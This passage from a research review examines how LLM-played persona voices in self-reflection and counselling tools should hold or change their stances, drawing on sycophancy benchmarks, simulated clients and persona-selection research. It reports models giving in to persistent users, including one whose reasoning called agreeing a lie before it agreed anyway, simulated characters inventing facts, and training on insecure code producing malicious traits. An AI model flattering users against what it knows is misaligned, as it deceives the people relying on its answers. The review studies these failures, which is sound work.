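Training on the persona score raised it by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% for simulated patients and 20.6% for students. But Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward treats identity as static and may penalise justified changes. For example, a patient who improved because the counselling was good could lose points.

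### How often models give way to a user

Role-play benchmarks mostly check whether a character matches its description. Sycophancy research tests whether a model keeps its view when a user objects, and the results strengthen the case for holding each character fixed.

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, built a test called SYCON Bench. In one part, they assigned a model a side in a debate, and the "user" then sent the same message four times, disagreeing without giving a reason. They recorded when the model first left its side and how often it switched. On a scale that ends at five, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left its side at 0.83 on average, while its 72-billion-parameter version lasted until 4.90 and GPT-4o until 4.67. Larger models could already keep an assigned stance against empty disagreement. They did much worse when they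 had to correct a false belief in a question and keep correcting it, with GPT-4o scoring 2.92.

Real users give reasons and change tactics, so *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to play a persistent, mistaken user who responded to the tested model's last reply, for up to 25 turns. At each turn, this user chose one of 24 tactics, such as saying that everybody knows their claim is true. A judge scored each reply from 4, for firmly holding the correct position, to 0, for asserting the user's false claim as a general truth. Only a 0 counted as a collapse. The test used 100 questions built on factual errors and 100 built on stereotypes.

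| Model | Factual error: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The factual columns include some questions (2% to 8%, depending on the model) that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own results. Even so, a test that stopped after five turns would have missed many of the failures.

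The models often gave way while their written reasoning still contained the right answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal electromagnetically, and held out until turn 12. In its reasoning at that turn, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but its reply agreed with the user and left the note out. For the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. A Saver could likewise have a good answer to Ana and still tell her what she wants to hear.

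More recent models also give way under pressure, though instructions help a lot. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with five user messages. With an ordinary prompt, the models abandoned a supported position under pressure alone in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios on average, ranging from 14% to 46%. A prompt that put accuracy first cut this to 5%. These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

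The accuracy prompt also made the models colder. In scenarios that tested how well they acknowledged what the user had shared, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. A third prompt, which told the models to be both firm and warm, reduced GPT-6 Astra's overall sycophancy rate from 27.4% to 8.2%, and all four models tested with it stayed as warm as before or became warmer. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that a developer should specify a character's stance and manner separately, because an instruction about one can alter the other.

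### Whether a persona makes a model firmer

The models in SPINE had no personas. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested the effect of adding them in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They gave 13 small open models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and sought agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B.

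Yet in nine of the 13 models, the average persona agreed less often than the same model without a persona. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.36 to 0.05. Shah and colleagues suggest that having a persona to stick to makes the model less likely to agree. A simpler explanation is that the default assistant is a very agreeable character, so replacing it with almost any other lowers the score.

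Hong and colleagues found something similar over several turns. They compared a prompt that encouraged the model to think independently with one that had it reason as a third person called Andrew. In the debates, the Andrew prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 1.10 to 4.02 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 2.81 to 4.56. GPT-4o was already close to the maximum and did not improve. The Andrew prompt didn't reliably help with false beliefs, and GPT-4o's score there fell slightly, from 3.25 to 3.04.

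So a persona can make a model firmer, but a gentle one may undo some of the benefit. If Ana's Saver is meant to be kind, its prompt should also state what it thinks and what would change its mind. It is uncertain how much this would help, because Shah and colleagues used single prompts and small models, and Hong and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Neither experiment shows how well a persona on a current model would hold up after twenty turns with a determined user.

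### Firm without being repetitive

The main objection to fixed characters is that they can trap a user in repetition, as some of InnerPond's circling voices did. A test that rewards firmness can miss this problem. Tang and colleagues tested a version of Olmo that had not been trained as an assistant, and it often settled into repeating the same reply. The judge counted each repetition as holding firm, so this model had the lowest collapse rate on stereotypes, 8%. Tang and colleagues recognised that it was not engaging with the user and left it out of their further analyses.

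Defenders of fixed characters can reply that a character can keep its stance while its arguments develop. If Ana shows the Saver a quote for the mooring, it can stop talking about mooring fees and ask what a new hull would cost. If she has a surveyor's report on the hull, it can ask where she would live if she fell ill. The Saver still opposes the sale, but Ana now has a better list of things to find out. This is a good answer to the complaint about repetition, and InnerPond's "Skip" message was meant to have this effect.

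The argument for an independent voice supports making a character resist pressure, but not making it resist good reasons. A Saver that always finds another objection is as uninformative as one that always agrees, because it rejects sound and unsound arguments alike. Ana might still learn from its questions, but she could not treat its continued opposition as a sign that her plan was bad.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) defines this combination formally. A model is pressure-independent if its answers stay the same when someone merely asserts authority, and evidence-responsive if they change when the evidence does. A model that lacks either property counts as sycophantic. By this standard, counting reversals alone is misleading. When Pulipaka and colleagues applied SYCON Bench's method to 55 conversations in which the user produced good new evidence, it recorded 25 as flips, although changing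 position was the right response.

Models can learn to make the distinction. Do and colleagues trained two small models on examples of students who changed their answer only after relevant feedback. On arithmetic problems, the Selective Flip Score rose by 0.555 for Qwen3-4B and 0.447 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a more varied set, it rose by 0.25 and 0.09, respectively. The score is a better target than plain consistency because it rewards a character for changing at the right moment.

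It is harder to apply to a character that speaks for part of the user. In SPINE, emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic. Ana's feelings have no bearing on how traffic lights work, so a model should ignore them there. But if she tells the Saver that worrying about money has made her miserable for years, the Saver should take that into account, because it is relevant to whether she should keep the flat. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that tests which give a model facts about a user may confuse sycophancy with personalisation.

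### What the arguments require

The arguments for stability differ in what they require to stay fixed. The table applies each argument to the character's facts, manner, stance and loyalty.

| Part of the character | To give independent opposition | To simulate a person | To be recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Those its case relies on | Fixed, unless events change them | Fixed |
| Manner | Free to vary | Fixed where it affects the exercise | Fixed |
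| Stance | Fixed against pressure, open to reasons | Fixed until something would change that person's mind | Free to vary |
| Whom it speaks for | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Only loyalty has to stay fixed in every case. A Saver that starts speaking for the Traveller no longer opposes, simulates or resembles the character Ana was talking to. The case for fixing stance is the weakest, although stance is the part that InnerPond's prompt protects most explicitly and that sycophancy tests measure.

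## The case for characters that change with the user

A character's stance has the least reason to stay fixed, and for some purposes the character exists so that its stance can change. A trainee counsellor talks to a simulated smoker to learn what brings a smoker closer to quitting. A reader follows the hero of a novel to see how events change him. *The Drama Machine* (Magee, Arora and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea about fiction to Aristotle, who thought a plot should centre on a reversal through which the hero recognises something. Oedipus, for example, can't carry on as before once he learns that his wife is his mother.

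In Dialogical Self Theory, too, I-positions shift in response to one another, so a Saver that ends every conversation unchanged has repeated its part without taking in anything Ana said. Some InnerPond users found voices like that tiring, so InnerPond recommends "coherent evolution".

If a voice can be satisfied, the user can also learn what satisfies it. If some answer could have calmed P6's hesitant voice in InnerPond, she might have discovered whether she feared the exam itself or, say, disappointing her parents.

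A character that changes with the user doesn't have to give way easily, but someone or something has to judge whether the user has given it enough reason to change.

### A fear that the user can comfort

MIND (Multi-agent INner Dialogue) is the clearest design of this kind. Chen and colleagues based MIND on a virtual-reality exercise in which a person comforts a figure that represents them, then changes places with it and hears their own words. Existing versions used fixed scenes and scripts, which MIND replaces with four agents. The trigger writes a scene around the user's worry. The devil voices distorted thoughts that a person with that worry might have, such as treating one failure as proof of permanent failure. The guide advises the user on how to answer, and the user then comforts the devil. Finally, the strategist decides whether the devil's thinking should improve and plans the next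 scene.

Write $W$ for the user's worry and $T$ for the theme they choose. In round $i$, $S_i$ is the scene, $D_i$ the devil's thoughts, $G_i$ the guide's advice, $M_i$ a running summary, $C_i$ the user's comforting words and $P_i$ the strategist's plan. Each $\pi$ is a call to the model with one agent's prompt. After the opening round, the system runs as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
S_i &= \pi_{\text{trigger}}(C_{i-1}, P_{i-1};\, W, T)\\
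D_i &= \pi_{\text{devil}}(C_{i-1}, P_{i-1}, S_i)\\
(G_i, M_i) &= \pi_{\text{guide}}(S_i, D_i)\\
P_i &= \pi_{\text{strategist}}(M_i, C_i)
\end{aligned}$$

In the first round there is no comfort or plan yet, so the trigger uses the worry and the theme, and the devil uses the worry and the scene.

The plan $P_i$ makes the devil a changing character. In the next round, the devil's prompt includes the user's comforting words and the strategist's description of how the devil's thinking has shifted, so the devil doesn't decide for itself whether the comfort worked. The equations leave out two other parts of the prompt, the type of distortion and a record of the devil's earlier thoughts, which help keep the devil recognisable.

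Chen and colleagues wrote both prompts to make change slow. They told the strategist that the character's thoughts should shift only when the comforting words fit very well, and that a rebuttal is likely. They told the devil that it always has some distortion and is more likely to argue back than to agree. The story ends when the strategist judges that no distortion remains.

Their worked example, in Chinese, concerns a student who studies hard but gets poor marks, and has concluded that effort is useless in a society that rewards talent. The trigger put a girl alone in a study room at two in the morning, with a failed exercise and a notebook that had a proverb about hard work being rewarded. The devil, speaking as the girl, called the proverb a lie and said she would fail next time too. The guide suggested sympathising first and then looking for evidence against this conclusion. The comforter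 asked whether she had ever done well in an exam. The strategist then wrote that the girl still felt stupid but had begun to wonder whether her method was the problem.

In the second round, the devil recalled a linear algebra exam that had gone fairly well. By the fourth, it said it felt much better, though it still thought many paths would be closed to someone without a degree. Supporters of changing characters want this kind of change, in which the worry stays recognisably the same but the thinking about it becomes less rigid.

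The example also has two weaknesses. First, the devil's thinking improved in all four rounds, although according to the prompts comfort would usually fail. The strategist is told to judge the comfort, but its prompt also gives repairing the distortion as the purpose of the story, which is a strong hint about the verdict. Second, the devil invented the linear algebra exam, since the comforter had only asked whether there had been any good results. With a real student, the agent would have eased her fear with evidence about her own life that might be false.

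Chen and colleagues asked seven practitioners, including a psychiatrist, two psychotherapists and two nurses, to rate MIND from 1 to 5 on six qualities such as immersion and emotional relief. MIND scored 5 for both interest and satisfaction. It matched or beat counselling, a chatbot and the older empathy exercise on the other qualities, and its engagement score was 17.1% higher than that of counselling, which came second.

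These ratings are weak evidence that MIND helps anyone. A language model played the user so that the system could run automatically, and the researchers excluded people who were currently mentally ill. The practitioners were therefore estimating how much relief somebody else would feel. The empathy exercise was a text imitation of the virtual-reality original, with a model playing a crying child. The perfect scores also look unreliable, because average satisfaction ranged from 3.71 to 4.49 when practitioners rated five examples from each of seven themes. Scores fell when Chen and colleagues removed the strategist, which is some evidence that the rule for change matters, but they generated only three examples for each reduced version.

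### A hidden critic who revises the character

In the Drama Machine, a changing character consists of two agents, an Ego and a Superego. The Ego talks to another character, who never sees the Superego. The Superego can rewrite the Ego's system prompt, reword the other character's lines before the Ego receives them, or criticise the Ego's draft replies. Rewriting the prompt had less and less effect as the dialogue grew. Magee and colleagues think this was probably because the prompt made up a shrinking share of the text. They wrote two short plays and ran each with and without the Superego.

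In the first play, an interviewer called Sasha talks to Jenny, a fifty-year-old woman who resents her childhood. Without the Superego, Jenny began scornful and ended grateful for the interview and excited about her future. A similar redemption appeared in many runs, whatever the model and settings. With the Superego, Jenny became more suspicious. When Sasha tried to lighten the mood by asking about her lemon bars, the Superego reworded the question as an attempt to find weaknesses to exploit. Jenny replied that her baking was "none of your concern" and declared the conversation over.

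Jenny changed in both versions, but neither change was a reasonable response to how Sasha had treated her. In the first, she drifted towards the cheerfulness of the default assistant character, which Magee and colleagues attribute to the model's training to be helpful and harmless. In the second, the Superego made her more hostile while Sasha remained kind. A hidden agent that can reword the user's lines is therefore risky in a system for self-examination. Ana could offer her Saver a concession, see it react as if she had attacked it, and have no way of finding out why.

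In the second play, the Superego changed a character's manner. Timothy, a rebellious young man whom Sasha is questioning about a crime, drafted an indignant reply. The Superego commented that the indignation felt forced, and he sent a calmer reply that acknowledged what Sasha was trying to do. He was more changeable than in the version without the Superego, where he stayed a cynical stereotype throughout, but he also kept discussing his trust in Sasha while a man with a gun stood in the bar.

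Magee and colleagues asked Claude to score the scripts as a theatre critic. Adding the Superego raised the scores for behavioural change from 5 to 7 out of 10 and for introspection from 6 to 8, for both characters. But Claude praised the second Jenny for having integrated her past into her creative work, which fits the first Jenny much better than the second, who broke off an interview over lemon bars. The transcripts are better evidence than the scores, and they show that removing the Superego changes what becomes of a character. Whether the Superego improves the drama is a matter of taste, and Magee and colleagues concede that both characters' introspection soon feels repetitive.

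### Splitting the persona into a core and a state

MIND's devil has some lasting features and a current frame of mind, which a separate agent updates. Developers can apply the same idea to any persona. They divide the prompt into a core $K$, which never changes, and a state $z_t$, which a rule updates after each message $x_t$ from the user:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, x_t;\, K), \qquad y_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid K, z_{t+1}, C_t)$$

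As before, $C_t$ is the transcript and $y_{t+1}$ is the character's next line. The rule $f$ can be ordinary program code, a separate model call like MIND's strategist, or a mix of both.

The Saver's core would contain its dry manner, its concern for Ana's security and the year she could not pay the rent. Its state could be a list of objections, each marked open or answered: she has no reserve, no income from the flat, and no way back if she hates the boat. When Ana says she has two years' costs in the bank, the program marks the first as answered, and the Saver stops raising it. Once all three are answered, the prompt allows the Saver to drop its opposition.

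The views of an ordinary persona agent can change too, but the change happens somewhere in the transcript without anyone deciding on it. When the character's state is stored separately, the developer can look up which message changed the character and undo the change if it was a mistake. Ana could do the same if the program showed her the list of changes.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) use this division in *Modeling Layered Consciousness with Multi-Agent Large Language Models*. A Fixed State holds the person's traits and long-term memories, and a Flexible State holds recent events, needs and moods. Three agents, standing for self-awareness, the preconscious and the unconscious, discuss a situation until they agree on a response. Describing needs and moods in sentences worked better than using numbers or labels. A model acting as judge preferred the fine-tuned version 71.2% of the time, but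 the fine-tuning was meant to make the unconscious agent more emotional, so the figure doesn't show whether dividing the state helped.

### Simulated clients who have to be won over

In motivational interviewing, a counsellor draws out a client's own reasons for changing a habit instead of arguing for change. A simulated client has to keep the same background and beliefs throughout, but become more willing to change if the counsellor does well.

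In *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated client a profile with a background, one possible motive for change, beliefs that stood in the way, a plan the client would accept, and a receptivity score from 1 to 5. Each client also had a state, which was their current stage of change. A client who denied having a problem began to consider change only when the counsellor mentioned that client's motive, and began to plan only after the counsellor had dealt with the beliefs blocking change.

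At each turn, the program also chose a type of reply, such as denying, hesitating or accepting. It based the choice on the average of two sets of probabilities. The model estimated one set from the conversation, and the other came from how often clients at the same stage and level of receptivity had given each type of reply in recorded sessions. The second set reduced the model's tendency to make the client agree.

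The rules made the clients slower to become motivated to change and more faithful to their profiles. Clients with only a profile in their prompt were motivated to change by the twentieth turn in 96% of sessions, compared with 69% under the rules and 48% in the recorded sessions. Their motive matched the profile in 53% of sessions without the rules and 73% with them.

The best evidence that a developer can control willingness comes from a small expert test. Yang and colleagues set clients' receptivity to 1, 3 or 5, and experts who read the sessions gave average ratings of 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3. When clients had only the profile and a list of possible actions, the ratings were 5.0, 4.3 and 5.0, so the setting made almost no difference.

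Experts rated the realism of the rule-governed clients 3.16 out of 5, higher than the profile-only clients (2.38) but well below the clients in recorded sessions (4.72). The experts were co-authors and judged only four clients in this test. The recorded sessions came from demonstration videos with actors, so the ratings partly reflect how much a client resembled an actor playing one.

*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such clients can be used to tell good counselling from bad. The researchers built 83 clients from transcripts of real smokers talking to a chatbot. In their system, Evoke-Sim, a client must first voice at least one reason for quitting and one against. The program then keeps a score over the last ten turns, adding for statements in favour of change and subtracting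 for statements against it. At a score of 3, the client becomes willing to discuss next steps. The prompt also has the client reveal motives and barriers one at a time, and only if the counsellor asks for them.

Three simulated counsellors then talked to every client. One was deliberately confrontational, another had a good general prompt, and the third had the same prompt plus the simulator's own signals about the client's state. The table shows the share of clients who committed to a next step.

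| Counsellor | Clients with a profile only | Clients with a profile and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| Good general prompt | 94% | 23% |
| Good prompt plus state signals | 100% | 99% |

The column for profile-only clients is more informative. All the agents ran on GPT-5.2, and when the smokers were given only an ordinary persona prompt, a bully could talk them into quitting nine times out of ten. A trainee could not learn from such clients which approach works.

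The 0% in the other column mainly confirms that the program follows its rules, because Zhu and colleagues wrote them so that a client refuses or defends smoking whenever the counsellor breaks the method's principles. The counsellor who reached 99% had access to the same signals that the client's rules used. Nobody has checked whether real smokers respond in these proportions.

The rules also failed to stop the clients from inventing facts. With the generally prompted counsellor, 47% of the rule-governed clients' turns contained an invented fact, compared with 55% for profile-only clients and 7% for real clients. So a developer who adds rules for a character's willingness still needs a separate way to keep its history consistent.

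### Persuaded or worn down

A difficult objection to characters that change is that a model's tendency to please the user can look like growth in the character. If the Saver drops its opposition after six messages from Ana, she may have answered its worry, or the model may have given in because she persisted. Rules for when a character changes don't remove this problem, because in most designs a model still has to judge whether the user's words met the condition.

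An agent can appear to be persuaded when nobody has persuaded it, so reading the conversation isn't enough to tell whether the agent responded to the others. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), groups of six persona agents debated policy questions. The agents gave reasons, replied to one another and often changed sides. But with five of the six models tested, groups ended up with nearly the same split of opinion whether or not agents could see what the others had said.

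A developer can find out more by running the same conversation many times up to the point of challenge, and then varying only the challenge. In some runs, Ana gives the Saver a good reason: she has two years' costs in the bank. In others, she gives an empty one of the same length, in the same tone and with the same insistence: she has thought about this for a long time and is quite sure. In the rest, she talks about something else. Let $g$, $e$ and $n$ be the shares of runs in which the Saver changes its stance after the good reason, the empty reason and no challenge. Then

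$$g - e = \text{persuasion}, \qquad e - n = \text{giving way}, \qquad n = \text{drift}$$

For a well-designed Saver, the first difference would be large and the other two small. These differences describe how the Saver tends to behave and can't be used to diagnose a single conversation.

Do and colleagues tested simulated students in much the same way, using feedback on the wrong mistake as the empty reason. The closest study with ordinary assistants is Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025). Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and were then challenged with a different answer. In about half the cases the model had been right and the challenge was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true. The last column divides the first rate by the second, like the earlier ratio for the Saver's concessions.

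| Form of the challenge | Switched when the challenge was right | Switched when the challenge was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, formal tone | 66% | 45% | 1.5 |
| Answer without reasons, formal tone | 32% | 16% | 1.9 |
| "The answer should be…", casual tone | 93% | 76% | 1.2 |
| Both answers side by side, no user | 56% | 31% | 1.8 |

The two formal challenges are the fairest to compare because they differ mainly in whether they contain reasons. Adding reasons raised switching by about 35 percentage points when they led to the right answer and by about 29 when they led to the wrong one. The models responded far more to the presence of an argument than to whether its conclusion was true, but they also responded to its quality. In a sample of 319 cases, a separate model rated the arguments on a 25-point scale. It rated successful challenges slightly better than the original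 answers and failed ones clearly worse.

The casual challenge is more worrying for anyone designing a character for conversation. It gave no reason, yet the models changed their position 84.5% of the time overall, compared with 56.1% when the challenge gave full reasoning. Part of that gap may come from the wording, because the formal prompts also told the model to consider its earlier analysis and the casual ones didn't. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025, had no personas and faced only a single challenge, so we can't tell from these figures how a current model would play the Saver.

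In the simulated emergency consultations of *SycoEval-EM* (2026), models gave in to five persuasion tactics at similar rates, from 35.1% to 39.3%, so changing the style of an empty reason may matter little. The amount of argument matters more. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* reports that sustained argument for one side drew sycophantic agreement two to three times as often as a direct question, though Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back in about a fifth of cases. The test should therefore run the good and empty versions for the same number of turns.

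Two further signs could help to distinguish persuasion from giving in. A persuaded character should be able to connect its change of view to its own concerns. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) measures something similar by counting how many details of a simulated person's background are used in their assessment of an argument, and finds that fuller backgrounds help. A persuaded character should also keep its new view. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) checks this by asking agents for their stance again after unrelated conversation.

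A character's persistence in a new position is weaker evidence than it seems that it changed for a reason. Jang and colleagues found that restating an agent's starting position in a single line sharply reduced later changes, and that the effect depended on the agent's own earlier words being in its context. A Saver that gave way for no reason could therefore stick to its concession only because the transcript now contains it. Designers can use the same effect by having the program repeat the character's current state in every prompt, which should make the character hold its position until a rule changes it.

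Nobody appears to have run the full test on agents that voice the sides of a real user, where it is harder to say which reasons are good. One solution is to use two voices and two messages. Suppose Ana has a third voice that fears being lonely on the water. The news that she has found a tenant addresses the Saver's concern but not the lonely voice's, while the news that a friend has a mooring nearby addresses the lonely voice's concern but not the Saver's. If each voice hears both messages, each message is a good reason for one voice and an irrelevant reason for the other, so the good and irrelevant reasons match exactly in tone, length and insistence. If the voices respond to reasons, each should change its position mainly in response to the message that addresses its own concern.

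This works when an outsider can see why a reason is relevant. When only Ana can say whether she has outgrown a fear or is tired of hearing about it, the program could propose the change instead of making it. It could show her the changed line in the Saver's state and ask whether it is true.

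## The case that one speaker stands behind every voice

A third position is that one model plays both the Saver and the Traveller, and its training as a helpful assistant limits how different the two can be, whatever their prompts contain. This casts doubt on an assumption shared by the arguments for fixed characters and for changing ones. Both assume that the developer can choose between a Saver that holds its ground and one that Ana can satisfy, and that either would be a distinct character from the Traveller.

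Some earlier results fit this position because in each one the characters shifted toward the underlying model's own habits. The scornful Jenny ended up grateful, the smokers agreed to quit even for a bully, and the simulated voters took on the model's politics.

When a developer uses a single model, it is uncontroversial that one program writes every line. But the claim that the program has its own leanings, which show through whichever part it plays, needs support.

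### Role play with nobody underneath

The best-known account of language models as role-players supports only the uncontroversial claim. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. Given a script that opens with a description of a character, a base model continues with what such a character would probably say. The conversation then adds to that short description or overrides it, and the character changes accordingly. A user can therefore lead an agent, sometimes by accident, into a role its designers never intended.

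Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A model that has agreed to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one fully specified character, and each new line narrows the range.

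The Saver's prompt mentions a year when Ana could not pay the rent. If she asks which month was the worst, the Saver will probably name one, and a regenerated reply may name another. The linear algebra exam that MIND's devil "remembered" may have been invented in the same way. Shanahan and colleagues point out that made-up answers vary widely over repeated runs, while answers based on information stored in the model vary little, so a developer can check for inventions by regenerating the reply several times. They also note that an agent can write down its choice where the user can't see it. A line in the Saver's stored state would serve as such a record.

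On this account, the model has no underlying character with opinions of its own. Users who provoke a chatbot into making threats have found another character that the training text supports, not the model's true voice, because "it is role-play all the way down". That ought to encourage anyone designing several characters, since there is no true voice to make the Saver and the Traveller sound alike. But Shanahan and colleagues limit the account to base models. They call the effect of further training unclear and suggest that it may start to break down the distinction between the model and the role it plays. InnerPond, like most systems of its kind, runs on a model that has had this training.

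### What the word "I" refers to

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, asks what a language model's "I" refers to. It could refer to the weights, the program that runs them for many users at once, the instance that serves one user, or a single conversation. Shanahan sees no need to choose. If a model tells a user "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", "I" must refer to something larger than the conversation, because any such learning happens later. If the user then objects to a remark made in a different chat window, the model can reasonably deny having made it, because "I" now refers only to the current conversation.

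A self of this smaller kind starts with the conversation, becomes active each time the user sends a message, and is inactive in between. It consists of a transcript and a program, so anyone can copy it, edit it, merge it with another or continue it on a different model. Shanahan presents these conceptions as ways of talking that fit how the systems work, and denies that there is a hidden fact about what "I" really means. The discussion does not cover models that carry memories between conversations, as ChatGPT now can.

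Whether Ana's agents, the Saver and the Traveller, are one self or two depends partly on which of the two conceptions we use. If the self is the model, they are one self, because they share their weights. If the self is a transcript plus a program, the answer depends on the set-up. With separate calls, each agent has its own prompt and its own copy of the transcript, which is enough to make them two selves. With multi-persona prompting, there is only one text, and one self writes both parts.

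Even with separate calls, little besides the orchestrator's bookkeeping keeps the two characters apart. If the orchestrator swapped their system prompts and labels between rounds, the model would write the Saver's next line with no sign that anything had changed. That bookkeeping may be enough for Ana's purposes, but it would not be if training had given the model a character that persists through every swap of prompts.

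### How training selects a default

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, take up the case that Shanahan and colleagues left open. All three work at Anthropic, and they credit the basic idea to others. They argue that a model first learns to simulate many characters, because it can't predict text well otherwise. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, it has to represent what each of them knows and wants. On their account, later training then picks out one of these characters and refines it into the default assistant character, which they call the Assistant.

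One piece of evidence for this view is that models trained to write insecure code when the prompts don't ask for it also start expressing a wish to harm people. This is hard to explain as just a new coding habit, but it would follow if training changed the model's picture of the Assistant, since someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is likely to be malicious in other ways. The wider change disappears when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, because a helpful character would also comply with that request.

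When a system has several characters, it matters whether the Assistant's traits stay in the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide whether the model would have to work out a probability with dice (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The message broke off just before the result, and the model completed it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference persisted across many variants with other tasks and with the sides reversed, while the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

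The model was writing the user's words, yet they followed the Assistant's preferences. One explanation, which Marks and colleagues call persona leakage, is that training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, perhaps in every character it plays. If so, Ana's two agents might both drift towards the balanced compromise a helpful assistant would propose, and she would mistake their agreement for the result of a real argument.

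The coin experiment falls short of showing that. It involved no assigned personas, and the preference strong enough to affect a coin flip was about mass poisoning, a much more extreme matter than narrowboats. Marks and colleagues also consider other explanations. The model itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, or it may have learned to write stories that go the way the Assistant would like.

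They remain unsure how much there is behind the Assistant character. At one extreme, in a view popular online, the model is an alien creature with its own goals and the Assistant is its mask. At the other, the model is a neutral engine that runs characters as an operating system runs programs. In between, they imagine the model as an actor whose own interests affect how he plays a part, such as one who argues for higher actors' pay while playing Hamlet.

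How trained models behave outside a chat is some evidence against the alien picture. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. Which picture is right matters less to Ana than whether both of her voices share a bias, which a leaking character could cause as easily as an actor with an agenda.

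### Measuring distance from the default

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character in the activations of three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each word. The researchers wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost. With each prompt, they asked the model the same 240 questions, such as what it thought of people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role and averaged the activations over the rest. They also averaged the activations from answers the model gave without a role.

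They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant character lay very close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default and the average role:

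$$v = \bar{a} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the model's average activation when it plays no role, $a_r$ is its average activation when it fully plays role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles. For activations $h$, the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how close the model is to its default at that moment.

To test whether this direction affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' activations along it. They used roles in which the models usually still identified themselves as an AI. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. With a push away from the default, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. With a stronger push, it spoke of praying to the god of the code. The answer without a push comes closest in the study to showing a default beneath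 an assigned character, because the prompt gave Qwen a job but Qwen still identified itself as a language model.

Lu and colleagues next measured how far ordinary conversations moved the models from the default. They gave the models no persona, had another model play the user, and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed near the default when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Some kinds of user message had a particularly strong effect on the models' position.

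| Kept the model near its default | Moved it away |
|---|---|
| Asking for a definite task, such as a checklist | Pressing the model to reflect on itself |
| Asking a technical question | Demanding to know what it experiences |
| Asking for edits to a draft | Asking for writing in a particular voice |
| Asking how to do something practical | Confiding something painful |

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from one reply to the next. A practical question could therefore bring the model back to its default range. In one example, Qwen was playing a broker of inside information for illegal trading. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, Qwen returned to that range and, in half of the runs, refused the next harmful request.

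Ana's conversation would mix topics from both columns. She might ask about mooring fees and then describe how frightened she was the year she fell behind with the rent. Her question about fees would tend to move the model towards the assistant, while her account of being frightened would tend to move it away, though not necessarily towards the Saver.

The axis measures distance from the default assistant, not from an assigned character. A Saver that slipped into the assistant's cheerful bullet points would therefore look stable, while one that played its dry, worried part well might appear to drift. To detect the loss of the Saver, a developer would have to measure distance from the Saver's own typical activations.

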